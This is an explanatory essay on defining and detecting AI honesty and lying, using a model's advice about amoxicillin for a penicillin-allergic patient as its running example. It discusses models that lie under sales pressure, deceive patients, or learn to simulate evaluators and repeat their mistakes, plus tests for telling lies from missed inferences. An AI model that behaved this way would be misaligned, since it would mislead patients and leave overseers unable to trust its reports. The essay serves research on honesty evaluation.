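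The denying model, by contrast, regularly affirms p, p → q and not-q, even though any two of these obviously imply that the third is false. If it believed* two of them, it would regularly deny an obvious consequence of its beliefs*, so it can believe* at most one. The conditions do not determine which. In a quiz about families of drugs, it might be good enough to say that the model believes* amoxicillin is a penicillin, but that would be a poor description of a model about to prescribe amoxicillin to a patient allergic to penicillin.

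## Honesty when beliefs are not closed

Suppose a model affirms that a patient is allergic to penicillin (p) and that, if so, the patient should avoid amoxicillin (p → q). When the patient asks about amoxicillin, the model replies that they need not avoid it (not-q). The model may be lying, or it may have failed to draw the conclusion from the two premises. Honesty depends on how a speaker's statements relate to the speaker's beliefs, so whether the reply is dishonest depends on what it means for the model to believe something.

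*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines a truthful system as one that states only what is true, and an honest system as one that states only what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* starts from lying, which it defines as making a statement that differs from one's belief in order to get someone to accept the statement. A model that says not-q while believing neither q nor not-q is not honest by the *Truthful AI* definition, but it is not lying by the MASK definition.

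### One reply, several verdicts

| What counts as belief | Believes q? | Believes not-q? | Verdict on the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever p and p → q imply (implicit belief) | yes | no | Dishonest, and a lie if the model means to mislead |
| Explicit belief in awareness logic, with axiom D | no | no | Mistaken but not a lie, though the model doesn't believe what it says |
| What the active fragment supports, if that is not-q | no | yes | Honest relative to that fragment |
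| What the model answers with no reasoning | no | yes | Honest at a budget of 0 |
| What the model answers after 200 tokens, if that is q | yes | no | Dishonest if it has done this reasoning |

The first verdict holds only if we treat not-q as something the model says rather than one of its beliefs. If not-q is a belief, the model's beliefs are inconsistent and it implicitly believes everything. Anything it said would then be honest by Evans and colleagues' definition, but would also contradict something it believes.

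If a model's beliefs are divided into fragments, the difficult case is one where one fragment supports not-q and another, perhaps active only in pharmacology exams, supports q. Evans and colleagues compare a divided AI system to a company whose spokesperson sincerely says something that other staff know to be false. We might say that the company lied even though the spokesperson didn't. They also warn that a system rewarded both for honesty and for useful falsehoods could learn to believe the falsehoods. A fragment that becomes active only when a falsehood is rewarded would have the same effect.

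If believing something just means answering in a certain way, then a model believes whatever it says in a given context and can never lie. To detect lies, a tester must therefore measure the model's belief in a different context from the one where it makes the suspect statement.

### Honesty as reporting a best guess

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define honesty without a list of beliefs. They represent the agent's view of the world as a causal model, a network of variables with probabilities for how each depends on its causes. A question asks for the value of one variable, Y. If P is the probability according to the agent's own causal model and o is what the agent observes, then:

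The answer y is honest if and only if no other value of Y has a higher probability under P, given o.

An honest agent reports its best guess. Suppose the agent's causal model gives a probability of 0.97 that amoxicillin is a penicillin. It also gives a probability of 0.98 that patients with a penicillin allergy should avoid amoxicillin if it is a penicillin, and 0.10 if it isn't. The probability that these patients should avoid amoxicillin is then 0.97 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.10, or about 0.95, so the only honest answer is that they should avoid it.

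An honest answer can be false. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When the referee repeats one of their rare mistakes, the call is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, honest and truthful answers coincide for agents that are capable enough and have enough information.

Honest answers in this sense need not be closed under entailment. Giving a best guess on a yes-or-no question means affirming a claim if its probability is above 50% and denying it if its probability is below 50%, so an agent with coherent probabilities can honestly affirm p and p → q and deny q. But if both premises have probabilities above 75%, the probability of q must be above 50%, so an agent this confident in the premises can't honestly deny q.

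### The impossibility theorem

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly, even about matters that its developers cannot check. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed it in 2021. Friedl and colleagues prove an impossibility theorem for training that relies on an evaluator's feedback, under three conditions:

1. The system earns a reward when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess about the truth.
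2. The evaluator makes no mistakes in the situations used for training, but would make some in at least one other situation.
3. The training method is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training, so it may produce any of them.

Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. An evaluation simulator gives whatever answer the evaluator would judge to be true.

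The proof compares an honest agent, which gives the answer most likely to be true, with a simulator, which gives the answer the evaluator will accept. Because the evaluator is always right in training, both agents give the same answers and get the same reward, so the training method may produce either one. Their answers differ only where the evaluator is wrong. For example, pharmacists might check a model's answers about familiar antibiotics perfectly but share a misconception about a new one. An honest model would contradict them about the new drug, whereas a simulator would repeat their mistake.

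The theorem shows that this kind of training can't guarantee an honest agent, not that dishonest agents are likely. It doesn't cover methods that favour honest agents on other grounds, such as evidence from a model's internal activity. A companion theorem assumes that the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. It shows that, under some technical conditions, every agent that performs optimally is then a dishonest evaluation simulator.

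### Agents that do not draw every inference

Friedl and colleagues note in a footnote that one agent may use the same causal model better than another, for instance because it has more computing power. They set this possibility aside and assume that all agents make optimal use of their world models. In an appendix, they also assume that an agent updates correctly on what it observes. They don't examine what happens without these assumptions, so the following analysis goes beyond their paper.

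One option is to keep the definition as it is. The honest answer is then whatever the agent's causal model implies, even if the agent hasn't worked it out, so a missed inference counts as dishonesty. This conflicts with Friedl and colleagues' claim that honesty is always attainable, even for agents with limited knowledge, because an agent can't report a probability it can't calculate.

The alternative is to define the honest answer as the value the agent has found most probable within its computing budget. A missed inference is then an innocent mistake. But an accurate causal model would no longer guarantee that a capable agent's honest answers are true, since the agent might not have finished the calculation. To check an agent's honesty, we would also need to know what it had computed from its causal model, not just what the model is.

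The impossibility theorem holds as long as its third condition does, because the proof needs only one possible agent that performs optimally in training and simulates the evaluator elsewhere. The condition may fail for limited agents. If predicting the evaluator takes more computation than answering the question directly, training may be unable to produce a good simulator, which would favour honesty, but the limits favour the simulator if predicting the evaluator is easier.

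If agents are limited, training could also produce a third kind of agent, one that tries to report its best guess but can't complete the longer inferences that new situations require. Its false answers could look just like a simulator's.

The companion theorem depends more heavily on optimal inference. In its proof, the agent counts as dishonest because its best guess is the truth but its answer repeats the evaluator's mistake. Suppose evaluators mistakenly reward a model for saying that allergic patients can take amoxicillin. If the model learns to repeat this without ever combining p and p → q, its answer doesn't contradict a best guess, because it has none. Under the budget-limited definition, the model isn't honest, since it isn't reporting a best guess, but it isn't lying either.

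### An earlier definition based on action

In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Ward, Belardinelli, Toni and Everitt defined belief by how an agent acts. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, summarise it, an agent believes φ if:

- it acts as though it had observed that φ is true;
- it would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

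Their example is a game in which one player decides whether to attack another, who may be strong or weak. When the second player is weak, it defends anyway to look strong, and the first player does not attack. The first player would also not attack if it saw that its opponent was strong, but would attack if it saw that its opponent was weak. It therefore falsely believes that its opponent is strong.

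By the definition of deception, S deceives T about φ if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes φ, and S does not believe φ. S doesn't need to believe that φ is false. A model that has worked out neither q nor not-q could therefore deceive a patient about not-q, provided it intended to influence the patient's decision.

Sahbane and colleagues do not discuss closure, but an invented example shows that the definition of belief doesn't require it. Suppose an agent must choose between actions A and B and considers the four possible worlds for p and q equally likely.

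| World | How much better A is than B |
|---|---|
| 1: p and q true | 3 |
| 2: only p true | −1 |
| 3: only q true | −4 |
| 4: neither true | 3 |

With no further information, A is better on average, so the agent chooses A. It would still choose A after observing p, because the values in worlds 1 and 2 add up to 2. It would switch to B after observing that p is false, because the values in worlds 3 and 4 add up to −1. So it believes p. By the same test, it also believes p → q and not-q, because for each of them the values add up to 2 in the worlds where it is true and −1 in the worlds where it is false.

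This agent has coherent probabilities and chooses optimally, yet by this definition it believes three sentences that can't all be true. It also gives p a probability of only 0.5. The definition picks out the observations that would support the agent's decision, and these need not be consistent with each other. The definition clearly preserves closure under logical equivalence, because observing either of two equivalent sentences rules out the same worlds.

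### Telling a lie from a missed inference

If a model says not-q because it has failed to combine p and p → q, helping it combine them should change its answer. If it is lying, removing its reason to lie should change its answer. These predictions suggest three tests, each of which can give misleading results.

A model that missed the inference may reach q if it can write out the steps first. But reasoning can also make a model more honest. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun, et al., 2026) gave models dilemmas such as whether to accept praise for a colleague's analysis when telling the truth would cost a raise of $1,000 to $100,000. The models chose the honest option over the deceptive one more often when they reasoned first than when they answered immediately, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect.

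The content of the reasoning did not fully explain this. Yuan and colleagues removed the part of another model's reasoning that revealed its decision, then asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict the choice from the rest. Its predictions were about 97% accurate when the choice was honest but only about 53%, close to chance, when it was deceptive. Deceptive choices were also more likely to flip when the researchers reworded the dilemma or drew a new sample. A change from not-q to q after reasoning or rewording could therefore mean that the model has abandoned a lie. The study is only indirect evidence about lying, because the models were recommending what to do in a dilemma, not deceiving anyone themselves.

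The written reasoning is more informative if it contains q and the model still tells the patient not-q. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, accept that an explicit plan to deceive is usually enough to establish deception. The absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence of honesty, since a model may deceive without writing that it is doing so.

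A tester can state p and p → q together in the prompt and then ask about q. The two-hop experiments suggest that this helps a model make inferences it would otherwise miss, because one model could combine some facts without written reasoning when both were in the prompt. But those experiments didn't test lying, and a lying model might also drop a false claim once the premises make it hard to defend.

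The prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the original prompt probably changed Gemini's beliefs about its identity. Similarly, a model that affirms q after reading the premises may have learned one of them from the prompt. Asking the model to state the premises itself would reduce this problem. If it still denies q, the tester should check whether it can draw the same inference about an invented drug that it has no reason to lie about.

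*The MASK Benchmark* asks a model about a fact neutrally and also gives it a prompt that pressures it to misstate that fact. If the model consistently says q when asked neutrally but not-q when writing for a company that sells amoxicillin, a missed inference is unlikely to explain the difference. If its neutral answers are inconsistent, the benchmark records no belief and therefore no lie. As a check, the researchers asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, and its replies agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of cases.

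But pressure can change more than the incentive. Smith and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered one of these prompts in the style of fiction, describing its character's posture and gaze. That answer could be role-play with no intention to deceive. A long prompt about a sales campaign may also keep the model from making an inference it would otherwise make. A tester can't always tell whether a neutral question is free of incentives, because training may have rewarded the model for reassuring patients.

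Varying the premises and the incentive together would separate the explanations better than any one test. These invented figures show how often a model might say not-q in 100 samples.

| Explanation | Neither | Premises only | Incentive only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed inference | 90 | 5 | 90 | 5 |
| Lie in response to the incentive | 5 | 5 | 90 | 90 |
| Firm false belief, or a lie kept up everywhere | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

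The last row is the hardest to interpret. Smith and colleagues point out that asking more questions is unreliable when a model keeps up a lie, and that inferring its beliefs from other contexts requires assuming those beliefs stay the same across contexts.

### A verdict that does not need beliefs

Evans and colleagues proposed avoiding this problem by judging AI systems on whether they make negligent falsehoods. A negligent falsehood is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, made when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Whether a statement counts as negligent depends on the information the system had, what AI systems of the time could do, and how much care the subject demands, but not on why the system made the statement.

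A current model that affirms both p and p → q can easily infer q. If the premises are true, telling an allergic patient that q is false is therefore negligent, whether or not the model believes q. That negligence is enough to hold a company responsible for the answer. To fix the problem, the company would still need to know whether the model lied or missed an inference, since training a model to reason better may not stop it from lying.
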